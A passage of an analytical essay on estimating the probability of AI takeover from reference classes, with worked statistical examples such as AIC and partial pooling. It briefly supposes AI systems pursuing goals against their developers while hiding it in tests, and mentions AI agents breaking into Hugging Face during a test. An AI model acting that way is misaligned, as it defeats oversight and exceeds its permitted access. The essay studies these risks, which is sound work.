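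The economist Robin Hanson preferred a reference class of actual transformations. He saw long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden jumps. Yudkowsky gives the figures in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

| What was growing | Time to double |
|---|---|
| The size of animal brains | 34 million years |
| The population of human hunters | 230,000 years |
| The population of farmers | 860 years |
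| The industrial economy | 15 years |

The three jumps were speed-ups of about 150, 270 and 57 times. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's projection, as Yudkowsky reports it, was one to two weeks. Three jumps are too few for a very precise projection. The class also covers growth rather than who controls the economy, which could double every month under either humans or AI. Someone might conclude from Hanson's figures that a huge change is possible, but the figures provide no base rate for takeover.

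Yudkowsky called this exchange "reference class tennis". His own class had two members, the origin of life and the arrival of human designers in a world previously shaped only by evolution. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that AI had belonged in their class. They could group AI with the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel if nothing happened, or with the start of farming if economic growth accelerated.

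Yudkowsky's main objection was that the experiments supporting the outside view concern a very different kind of forecast. In one of them, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it. They had usually finished 1 day early in the past, so their own record would have been a better guide than their plans. Past essays are about as similar to the next essay as they are to each other. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, and argued that self-improving AI doesn't come from the barrel that produced farming or failed prophecies.

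Hanson replied that it was unfair to portray the growth projection as an attempt to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't do that. Hanson thought the two views lay on a continuum, from outside views that use simple, well-tested categories to inside views that use deeper categories and longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to know how well people had reasoned in the past with categories such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky wanted to list the past events without labels and see how much they implied about AI. He thought farming would then imply very little.

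The barrel test is a good reason to reject taw's zero as a final answer. Applied strictly, though, it would also rule out base rates for most political events, which superforecasters predict with some success using loosely similar cases. Yudkowsky proposed reasoning about causes instead and making only weak, vague predictions. People who reason that way also have a track record, which nobody in the dispute had measured.

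### Failed apocalypses and dismissed inventions

In Palladium in 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor gave a much better history of something like taw's class. In his account, intellectuals first describe an extreme case in which some technology would destroy civilisation, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then argue more loosely that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though usually no one has refuted the original argument.

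Landau-Taylor thinks AI is following this course. *AI 2027*, a popular scenario of AI catastrophe, needed an added note explaining that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, which contradicts the cruder argument that people thought trains and electricity would end the world. A few Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, but the public took little notice.

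The list contains fewer false warnings than it seems to. The interwar fear of bombing and Ehrlich's forecast of famine were clearly wrong. But the warnings about nuclear weapons described what a nuclear war would do, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor credits new filters, incinerators and landfills with solving most of the pollution problem, and rich countries made industry adopt such measures in the 1970s, partly because of the warnings. Global warming is still under way. The list also includes AI, although its outcome is still in question.

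Landau-Taylor accepts that each forecast should be judged on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. The second point weakens the reference class as a source of base rates, because if technology becomes more dangerous every decade, the survival rate from the 1930s or the 1970s overstates the chance of surviving the 2030s.

In 2024, Alexander replied to a simpler version of this argument, that AI will be fine because people once thought coffee was dangerous and were wrong. Alexander answered that other fears came true, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Before using old panics as a guide, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, and Alexander knew of nobody who had. The audits of past health warnings come closest to making this comparison, but they leave out dangers that nobody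 warned about, and their results differ widely.

Alexander then found the same mistake in an argument for taking AI risk seriously. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story as a warning to people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander had liked the story, but realised that it too is a single example chosen because of how it turned out. Other experts called perpetual motion impossible and were right. Rutherford's error shows that confident experts can be wrong, and the coffee example shows that frightened people can be wrong, but hardly anyone denies either point.

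Seven years earlier, Alexander had put AI risk in a more favourable class, scientific ideas that had recently begun to be taken seriously. He did so in the Slate Star Codex essay that checked Beaty's ten mavericks. Nick Bostrom began writing at length about the dangers of superintelligence in the early 2000s. By 2017, researchers from MIT and Harvard were discussing their worries at a conference in Asilomar, California, and several universities had institutes working on the problem. Alexander thought it indefensible to claim a scientific consensus against Bostrom's theories, and equally wrong to claim one in favour.

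Alexander took this as a sign that science works well, since a field had come to take an insane-sounding theory seriously in about ten years. That follows only if the theory deserved to be taken seriously. If Bostrom is wrong, the same ten years could show that AI researchers are easily impressed. Ten years was also about the average delay for the vindicated ideas on Beaty's list, but nobody has measured how quickly false ideas come to be taken seriously. Some of the acceptance Alexander saw, such as the new institutes and the interest of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, came from people with money, and a false idea can attract them too.

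### Why the record contains no human extinctions

taw's zero and the list of failed apocalypses have a gap in common. If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face ten dangers, and each danger has a 10% chance of wiping out the civilisation that faces it. About 349 civilisations survive all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%). Their historians count ten warnings of extinction and no extinctions, and may conclude that such warnings are always wrong. If each danger had a 0.1% chance instead, about 990 civilisations would survive, and their historians would find the same record. The historians therefore can't use a count of past extinctions to tell a 10% danger from a 0.1% one.

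Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can learn anything from being alive. Some argue that they can't, because they could not have observed anything else, so their survival has a likelihood ratio of 1. The philosopher John Leslie gave a counterexample in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

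If Leslie is right, the historians can compare the two survival rates. The chance of surviving ten dangers is about 99% if each had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and about 35% if each had a 10% chance. The ratio between them, 2.8, is modest evidence for the lower figure. If the higher figure were 50% instead of 10%, the ratio would be about 1,000. So a long history of survival may be a good reason to reject very high estimates of past risks, but even on the more favourable view it is only weak evidence about whether they were 10% or close to zero.

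The gap in the historical record affects only outcomes that leave nobody to record them. Wars and plagues leave survivors, and an AI takeover might too, if it left people alive but powerless. A forecast with a date can also visibly fail, as Ehrlich's did. The gap isn't evidence for any warning, but it means the absence of past extinctions isn't strong evidence against one.

### Six classes and a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

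*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, published by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff in 2023, tries to calculate a starting probability for AI takeover from several reference classes at once. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than humans at most things.) Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to do this. One source for the calculation was the record of other species' extinctions.

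The method has four steps:

- choose classes of events that superhuman AI might belong to;
- find how often such events led to extinction, or what share of resources the newcomer took;
- convert these into a risk over ten years, over fifty years or for a single event;
- average the results, giving less weight to the less convincing ones.

Five of the six classes produced figures related to extinction. The table gives the fifty-year version.

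| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newly intelligent species | Other species it drives extinct | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs or meat | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that an incident kills everyone | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
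| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how the classes are combined, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. The sixth class, governments and corporations, produced only estimates of control. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%.

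AI systems could manage half the economy on human instructions, so it would be a mistake to read the control figures as a probability of takeover. Freitas-Groff notes that AI control in this sense might even be good for people.

The top row is based mostly on what humans did to mammoths and other large animals. It fits the usual argument for AI takeover, which is that a more intelligent newcomer pursues its own goals at everyone else's expense. But people build AI and have the chance to test it first, which mammoths could not do with humans. The bottom row fits the argument less well because an asteroid doesn't plan.

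The figures for inventions show how much the arithmetic depends on how somebody counts. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for estimating the rate of something that has never happened. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is:

**0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)**

With 7 inventions this comes to about 6%, and with 81 it comes to 0.6%, which are roughly the ends of the range in the table. So someone who lumps all weapons together as one invention will get a higher risk than someone who counts each weapon separately. If survivors would have seen no extinctions whatever the risk was, they can learn nothing from the count and are left with the formula's value for *n* = 0, which is 50%. Nobody should take that seriously as an estimate, because it is just what the formula gives without any evidence.

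The estimate also depends on the type of average. For newly intelligent species, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, but the geometric average, which gives very small values more influence, is 0.5%.

At least one of the published averages can't be right. The weighted average for the share of the economy that AI could take over is 30.5%, which is below the lowest value that went into it, 34.3%. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and this error concerns control, not extinction, but it is still a reason not to rely on the second digit of any of these figures.

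Freitas-Groff also gave three answers to the complaint about reference class tennis: some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results can show what range is reasonable, and people can at least see which class they need to reach a high or low number. The third answer is the strongest. The spread rules out little, because the two most extreme averages in the table differ by a factor of more than 1,000. But someone who puts the risk at 50% can see that few of these classes support that estimate, and someone who puts it at one in a million has to explain why the case of newly intelligent species should count for almost nothing.

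### Whether any class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no suitable reference class exists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster could use past cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that no reference class is perfect and that the problem is one of degree. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, and political forecasts are less reliable. They argue that the problem is so much worse for AI extinction that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

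A forecaster could instead use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, though nobody has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will progress and how governments will respond.

That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert ended at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

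Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle who is right, because scoring hardly penalises overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events of all kinds, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

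That number is so large because most of the imagined events aren't rare. A test made up of unlikely events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happened, the forecaster would look too pessimistic, because correct 1% estimates would produce that result only 5% of the time. So overestimates of rare events can be detected, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that skill at forecasting rare earthquakes or coups may not carry over to AI, which is the more serious part of their argument.

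They also think the existing estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, though employees of AI companies have reasons to play down the danger. The size and even the direction of the overall bias are uncertain.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the probabilities in public policy, where a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts. Someone could answer that a government that leaves AI alone also exposes people to a possible danger, and can't show that the danger is small. If the probabilities are worthless, neither policy can be based on them. Freitas-Groff's reply to critics of reference classes also applies here. He argues that a poor class can be the start of an estimate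 if people then adjust it for what is different about AI.

In 2026, some critics of AI safety made nearly the opposite complaint, that believers in AI takeover use the phrase "AI is different" to escape every reference class. If someone points out that rulers have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, believers reply that superintelligent AI will be more capable than any rebel. If someone points out that shortages of computing power limit how fast AI can improve itself, they reply that a clever enough system will find a way round them. Because the system doesn't exist yet, a believer can give it whatever property the argument needs, and no observation of present systems will count against that property.

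Believers who argue like this have made their claim impossible to test. But the phrase can also refer to a specific difference. Electricity and television had no obvious way to do all of people's mental work, and AI does, so their history is a weak guide to how far AI will go. Believers can answer the critics' charge by naming the difference in advance and saying what evidence would show that it doesn't matter. For example, someone who thinks AI is different because it can pursue goals against its developers' wishes should become less worried if increasingly capable systems stop doing so in tests, unless there is evidence that they are hiding it.

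Sceptics can also make their view untestable. If they class each new warning as a failed apocalypse prediction as soon as it appears, they will never identify a true one, because at that point no one can tell whether it will come true.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on AI being different. They call human extinction from AI an event like no other, and conclude that nobody can usefully estimate its probability. Many believers start from the same premise and conclude that the probability is high, but the premise alone doesn't support that. If AI belongs in no class with past events, then neither the failed predictions of apocalypse nor the extinction of the mammoths is evidence for or against takeover.

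## Choosing a class and doing the calculation

The difficulty of finding a reference class for AI is an extreme case of what philosophers call the reference class problem, which affects every use of statistics. Any event belongs to many classes at once, and those classes usually have different frequencies. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several methods for choosing or combining classes, and the estimate for AI takeover depends heavily on which method a person adopts.

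### Narrow classes and broad ones

The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century with an imaginary man, John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's illustrative figures, 98% of thirty-year-old men live another year, but only 90% of residents of India and 20% of men with cancer do. Smith belongs to all three groups, and logic alone doesn't determine which one to use.

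When one class contains another, Venn preferred the narrower one, provided it still had enough cases to give a stable average. It is harder to choose between classes that only partly overlap. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people who go there but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be correct and still support opposite predictions for an Englishman with tuberculosis. Venn guessed that the state of a man's lungs matters more than his birthplace, but he admitted that he had not drawn this from the figures. The proper remedy was to collect separate figures for English people with tuberculosis.

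Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science writing in the 1940s, turned Venn's preference into a rule that one should use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A doctor estimating a patient's chance of dying usually knows which class that is. The choice is much harder for political events, and Reichenbach took this as a sign that nobody knows the statistical laws of politics very well. Presumably nobody knows the statistical laws of AI takeover very well either.

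Reichenbach also answered the objection that a one-off event can't have a frequency. He thought that the probability of a single event is strictly a fiction, but a useful one, because someone who bets according to frequencies will win more often over a lifetime of bets, even if the bets are of different kinds. An estimate for AI takeover can therefore be one of the thousands of forecasts a person makes, even if takeover could happen only once.

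The narrowest class is not always the best, because it can be narrowed by irrelevant features. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) discusses Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler caught at New York's Kennedy airport. To sentence him, a court had to estimate how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips. It used the average for other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport in the same period, and ignored his day job as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Franklin considers the ideal class to be the cases that share every relevant feature, meaning every feature associated with a difference in the outcome.

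For the AI takeover claim, that ideal class might be ideas that began as neglected scientific hypotheses, warned of catastrophe and inspired a social movement. Greenhouse warming arguably qualifies, but few other ideas do. If there were three such ideas and one was true, the 95% confidence interval for the share of true ideas would be about 1% to 91%.

In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that a good statistical explanation should cite the factors that make a difference to the outcome. This gave him a rule for when to stop dividing a class. He called a class homogeneous if no further property divides it into parts with different frequencies, and the right class is the broadest homogeneous one. Shalizi, a statistician, gives the example of men who take birth control pills. None of them gets pregnant, but neither do other men, so there is no reason to divide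 men by whether they take the pill.

Hugh Lehman objected in 1972, in an article also called *Statistical Explanation*, that scientific explanations can't in general meet this condition. Past warnings don't meet it. In Allan Mazur's sample, the share of true warnings depended on their source, so his 31 cases are not a homogeneous class, and nobody knows how many other properties would divide them further.

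### Other accounts of probability

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a reference class remains even if probabilities are not frequencies. If a probability is a share of equally possible cases, someone has to choose the set of cases. If it is a physical tendency, such as a coin's tendency to land heads, someone has to say which features of the coin and the toss belong to the set-up. If it is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, its value depends on which evidence someone includes.

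Many people who give probabilities for AI takeover would say they are reporting a personal degree of belief. They can avoid the reference class problem if they allow any consistent set of beliefs, but then they have no grounds for criticising someone who says 0.001% or 99%. If they add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same point about medicine, where a doctor who calls a patient's prognosis a degree of belief still has to decide which objective facts should constrain it.

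Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith has one chance of surviving the year given that he lives in India and another given that he has cancer, and neither has to be *the* probability that he survives. This resolves the logical problem, but an insurer setting Smith's premium still needs a single number, and so does a government deciding how much to spend on preventing AI takeover.

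### Letting data choose the class

The same problem arises in court. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defence will point out that she smokes. If the jury tried to use everything known about her, the class would contain only her, and there would be no statistics for estimating her risk.

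Cheng argues that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a curve to fit some data. A straight line through a plot of students' grades against their hours of study may miss a real bend, while a very wiggly curve will follow random noise and so predict the next students badly. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the wiggly curve. Statisticians have formulas that reward a close fit and penalise complexity. A common one is Akaike's information criterion:

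**AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L***

Here *k* is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower score is better.

As an example, the table compares three ways of classing Mazur's 31 warnings. Both splits are invented, and the split by source is the same one that illustrated Mazur's finding earlier.

| Classes | True warnings | AIC |
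|---|---|---|
| All warnings together | 18 of 31 | 44.2 |
| Scientific source, other source | 13 of 16, 5 of 15 | 38.5 |
| Odd month, even month | 10 of 16, 8 of 15 | 45.9 |

Splitting the warnings by source improves the score, so an assessor should use separate rates for scientists and others. Splitting them by whether they appeared in an odd or even month makes the score worse, because two rates fit the data only slightly better than one, which isn't enough to justify estimating another number.

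Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the best possible class. The method ranks only the classes that somebody has proposed, which is enough in court, where a jury has to decide between two sides. Franklin calls the approach respectable but thinks other statistical methods are equally credible.

AIC is much less help with AI takeover, because it compares different ways of dividing the same set of cases, all with known outcomes. It can't compare Mazur's health warnings with a separate sample of scientific hypotheses, because the data are different. The method also works best for people who make many similar predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, by Roth and Tolbert, concerns fields such as insurance and criminal justice, where statistical models make predictions about huge numbers of people. If two models often disagree, an insurer can check which one did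 worse on the cases where they disagree and correct it. Nobody can do that for a single prediction about an event that has never happened.

### Combining classes

An assessor who can't choose between a narrow class and a broad one can use both. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It moves the rate in the narrow class towards the rate in the broad one, and moves it further when the narrow class has few cases:

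**estimate = (true cases in narrow class + *m* × broad rate) ÷ (cases in narrow class + *m*)**

The number *m* sets the weight of the broad class, measured in cases. Suppose that four of Mazur's warnings were about brand-new technologies and only one was true. The narrow rate is 25% and the broad rate is 58%. With *m* set at 10, the estimate is (1 + 5.8)/14, or 49%. If there were 40 such warnings and 10 were true, the narrow rate would still be 25%, but the estimate would fall to 32% because the narrow rate would be based on 40 cases instead of four.

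Statisticians usually estimate *m* from how much the rates differ across many classes. If the rates are all similar, *m* should be large. When there are only two or three classes to compare, as with AI takeover, the assessor can learn very little about *m* from the data and has to guess.

Partial pooling works best for a narrow class inside a broad one. When two classes only overlap, Reichenbach thought that no inference was possible without data on the cases that belong to both. Franklin gives the example of a Texan philosopher, supposing that 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. He calls the problem of combining the two figures unsolved, and warns that any combination will be unreliable when they conflict this badly.

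Thorn disagrees in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Among people in south-facing flats, 60% own cars, compared with 40% of people on the third floor. Thorn pairs each person from the first group with each person from the second, then keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does, because Robert is in both groups and must match himself. Both own cars in 24% of all the pairs (0.6 × 0.4), and neither does in another 24% (0.4 × 0.6). Both people own cars in half of the remaining pairs, so Robert's chance of owning a car is 50%.

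Thorn's rule multiplies the odds from the two classes. If 10% of the people in each class own cars, the rule puts Robert's chance of owning one at about 1%. But if 10% of everyone in the building owns a car, neither fact about Robert distinguishes him from his neighbours, and 10% looks like a much better estimate. The rule in effect treats 50% as the normal rate, so it counts any lower rate as evidence that Robert doesn't own a car. This is a serious drawback for assessing fringe ideas, because most of them are false.

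In *Model combination and adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser recommends a weighted average instead. Someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine its online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever has been the better guide. They can then adjust the result for anything unusual that they understand well, such as having just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. Muehlhauser also suggests that people say "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", which implies that there is only one suitable class.

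People can most easily fool themselves when making the adjustment. *Model Combination and Adjustment* cites processor speeds as a case in which understanding the causes worked better than extrapolating the historical trend. Speeds had risen for decades, but the rise ended in about 2004 because smaller transistors leaked too much current. A researcher who looked into this for Muehlhauser reported in the comments that engineers had known about the leakage well in advance and had warned that progress might stop between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would stop, and the industry's published targets for those years were far too optimistic. The causal argument looks more decisive in hindsight than it did to the people who understood it best at the time.

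It is also unclear what the weights in such an average mean. In standard Bayesian model averaging, each weight is the probability that one model is correct and the others are wrong. But the AI takeover claim is a scientific hypothesis, a warning and the cause of a movement all at once, so the weights can't be probabilities that it belongs to one class rather than the others. They can only express how closely someone thinks each class resembles the case of AI, and there are no data to correct them.

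### Four calculations for AI takeover

The table shows what each class implies for the claim. It includes two audits of past warnings because they gave such different results.

| The claim as | Calculation | Result | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific hypothesis | 1:49 × 10 = 10:49 | 17% | Both invented |
| A warning (Mazur) | 18 ÷ 31 | 58% | Counted |
| A warning (Green and Armstrong) | 0.5 ÷ 27 | 2% | Counted, plus an assumed prior |
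| The cause of a movement | odds × 1 | No change | A guess at the ratio |

**As a scientific hypothesis.** The 17% comes from the invented population of fringe ideas, in which 2% of ideas were true and experts were ten times as likely to accept a true idea as a false one. No historical sample supports either number. In replication studies, approval by forecasters had a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a prior of 2% only to 4%.

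The calculation also assumes that experts have accepted the claim, but most AI researchers have only stopped dismissing it. Experts probably take many false ideas seriously without endorsing them. If they come to take 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones seriously, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the result is 8%.

In the best-known survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, so it is strange to reach 17% on the grounds that researchers now take the idea seriously. The higher figure could still be reasonable if researchers tend to be too cautious, or if the two figures are estimates of different things.

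**As a warning.** Mazur's figure needs no further assumption except that AI resembles the health hazards he studied. For Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms, none of them judged accurate, the calculation uses the same formula that Freitas-Groff used for inventions that had never caused an extinction. The formula follows from a starting assumption called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which has the same effect as adding half an accurate alarm and half an inaccurate one to the count:

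**(0 + 0.5) ÷ (26 + 1) = 1.9%**

Another common prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one accurate and one inaccurate alarm and gives 3.6%. Mazur's figure stays within a percentage point of 58% with either prior. If the true rate were 11%, a sample of 26 alarms would still include no accurate ones about one time in 20. Green and Armstrong's count therefore can't exclude a rate several times higher than 2%, even if all their verdicts are right.

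**As the cause of a movement.** If movements with true and false premises are equally likely to succeed, the success of campaigns against AI doesn't change any starting estimate of the probability of AI takeover. This class therefore provides no separate estimate to include in an average.

### Counting acceptance twice

Having found that 58% of Mazur's warnings were true, someone might want to raise the figure because AI experts and the public now take the takeover claim seriously. Multiplying Mazur's odds by the invented ratio of 10 would do this:

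**18:13 × 10 = 180:13, or 93%**

This would be a mistake because all of Mazur's warnings had already become public controversies. The 58% is the share of those warnings that were true, so it already includes any evidence that public attention provides. Green and Armstrong likewise kept only alarms that experts, politicians and the media had endorsed. Multiplying their odds by 10 would count that endorsement twice and raise the probability from 2% to 16%.

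The likelihood ratio for public attention applies to a base rate for all warnings, including those that nobody noticed. If that ratio were 10, Mazur's odds of 18:13 would imply odds of 1.8:13 before any attention, which is a base rate of 12%. An assessor gets the same answer by starting from 12% and multiplying the odds by 10, or by starting from Mazur's 58% and not applying the ratio.

An assessor may still adjust the 58% for features that vary among Mazur's cases. In the invented split by source, for example, 81% of the scientists' warnings were true, so an assessor could fairly start at 81% for a warning that comes mainly from scientists. That would be generous for AI, because many early warnings came from writers outside universities and because the public has been hearing about several other AI dangers at the same time, which was a bad sign in Mazur's sample.

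### Hazards and catastrophes

The figures in the table also measure different things. Mazur counted a warning as true if the hazard was real, while Green and Armstrong counted one as accurate only if the harm occurred roughly as forecast.

By Mazur's standard, a warning that AI systems can escape their developers' control in harmful ways is arguably true already, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That incident was far less serious than losing control of the world. The scientific hypothesis that AI *could* take over is a separate claim, which might be true even if takeover never happens.

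Before comparing the figures, an assessor should convert each one into the probability of the same event, such as an actual takeover. That requires an estimate of how likely takeover is if the hypothesis or warning is true. The table gives two sets of guesses, with the probability of takeover set to zero if the hypothesis or warning is false.

| Starting figure | Lower guess | Result | Higher guess | Result |
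|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is true: 17% | 30% | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Hazard is real: 58% | 5% | 3% | 20% | 12% |
| Catastrophe arrives as forecast: 2% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |

With the lower guesses, the three results are close together, and Mazur's 58% is compatible with Green and Armstrong's 2%. If only one real hazard in twenty becomes the catastrophe people feared, a sample could contain mostly real hazards and hardly any accurate forecasts of catastrophe. With the higher guesses, the two audits still differ by a factor of six. Nobody has counted how often real hazards become catastrophes, and the answer for health hazards might be of little use for AI.

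Anyone who skips this conversion can easily overstate or understate the risk. Quoting 58% as the chance of an AI catastrophe treats every real hazard as a disaster, and quoting 2% as the chance that AI is dangerous at all treats every exaggerated forecast as a false alarm.

### Learning from people who saw the same evidence

How much a person should learn from experts' acceptance of an idea depends on what that person already knows. Suppose an experimental result turns up for 50% of true ideas and 5% of false ones, and experts accept an idea whenever they see this result. For someone who hears only that experts have accepted the idea, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a 2% probability to 17%. Someone who has read about the result should make the same update from the result itself. Hearing afterwards that experts were convinced should make no further difference, because the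 result would have convinced them whether the idea was true or false.

A person who multiplied by 10 twice would reach odds of 100:49, or a probability of 67%, by treating one experiment as two independent reasons for belief.

Experts usually know more than the public does, so their acceptance is seldom completely redundant. The general rule is:

**ratio for evidence and acceptance together = ratio for the evidence × ratio for acceptance, once the evidence is known**

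If the evidence and the acceptance together have a likelihood ratio of 10, and the evidence a reader has studied has a ratio of 4, then acceptance should multiply the odds by only 10/4, or 2.5. A reader who starts at 2% would go to 8% after studying the evidence, and to 17% after learning that experts accept the idea. Using the full ratio of 10 for acceptance would take the reader to 45% instead.

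In the replication studies, for example, the traders could see each finding's p-value. For anyone who had already read it, a favorable market forecast would have had a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

The rule matters most for people who follow AI closely, because they have already seen much of what changed the researchers' minds. Someone outside the field can reasonably learn more from those changes of opinion, but should still not count each one separately, because a hundred researchers who all reacted to one event do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

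An exception arises when a reader studies the evidence, finds it weak, and then learns that experts found it strong. The experts' acceptance is then new evidence that the reader may have misjudged the original evidence. How much it should count depends on whether experts in that field tend to judge such evidence well.

### What the weights do

Averaging 17%, 58% and 2% with equal weights gives 26%. This puts two thirds of the weight on warnings, because there happen to be two audits of warnings and only one estimate for scientific hypotheses. The table shows the average under other weights.

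| Weight on hypothesis (17%) | Weight on Mazur (58%) | Weight on Green and Armstrong (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 9% |

Different weights can give any answer from 2% to 58%. This range is narrower than the range of opinions people hold about AI, but wide enough to support both a relaxed policy and an alarmed one.

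The type of average matters too. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives low estimates more influence and produces 15% instead of 26%. Extending Thorn's rule to all three figures and multiplying their odds produces 0.5%. That result is hard to defend because the rule counts the 17% as evidence against the claim, even though 17% is more than eight times the starting base rate.

All these averages mix hazards, hypotheses and catastrophes. Converting the figures into probabilities of takeover first lowers the equal-weight average from 26% to 3% with the lower guesses, or to 8% with the higher ones. This conversion changes the answer more than most reasonable changes in the weights do.

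The table of weights also shows that whether AI takeover is classed as a hypothesis or a warning matters less than one might expect. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the hypothesis to Mazur's warnings raises the average by 4 points. Moving the same weight from Green and Armstrong's alarms to Mazur's raises it by almost 6, although both audits are about warnings. People who agree on the reference class but disagree about what makes a past warning true can therefore reach estimates further apart than people who choose different classes.
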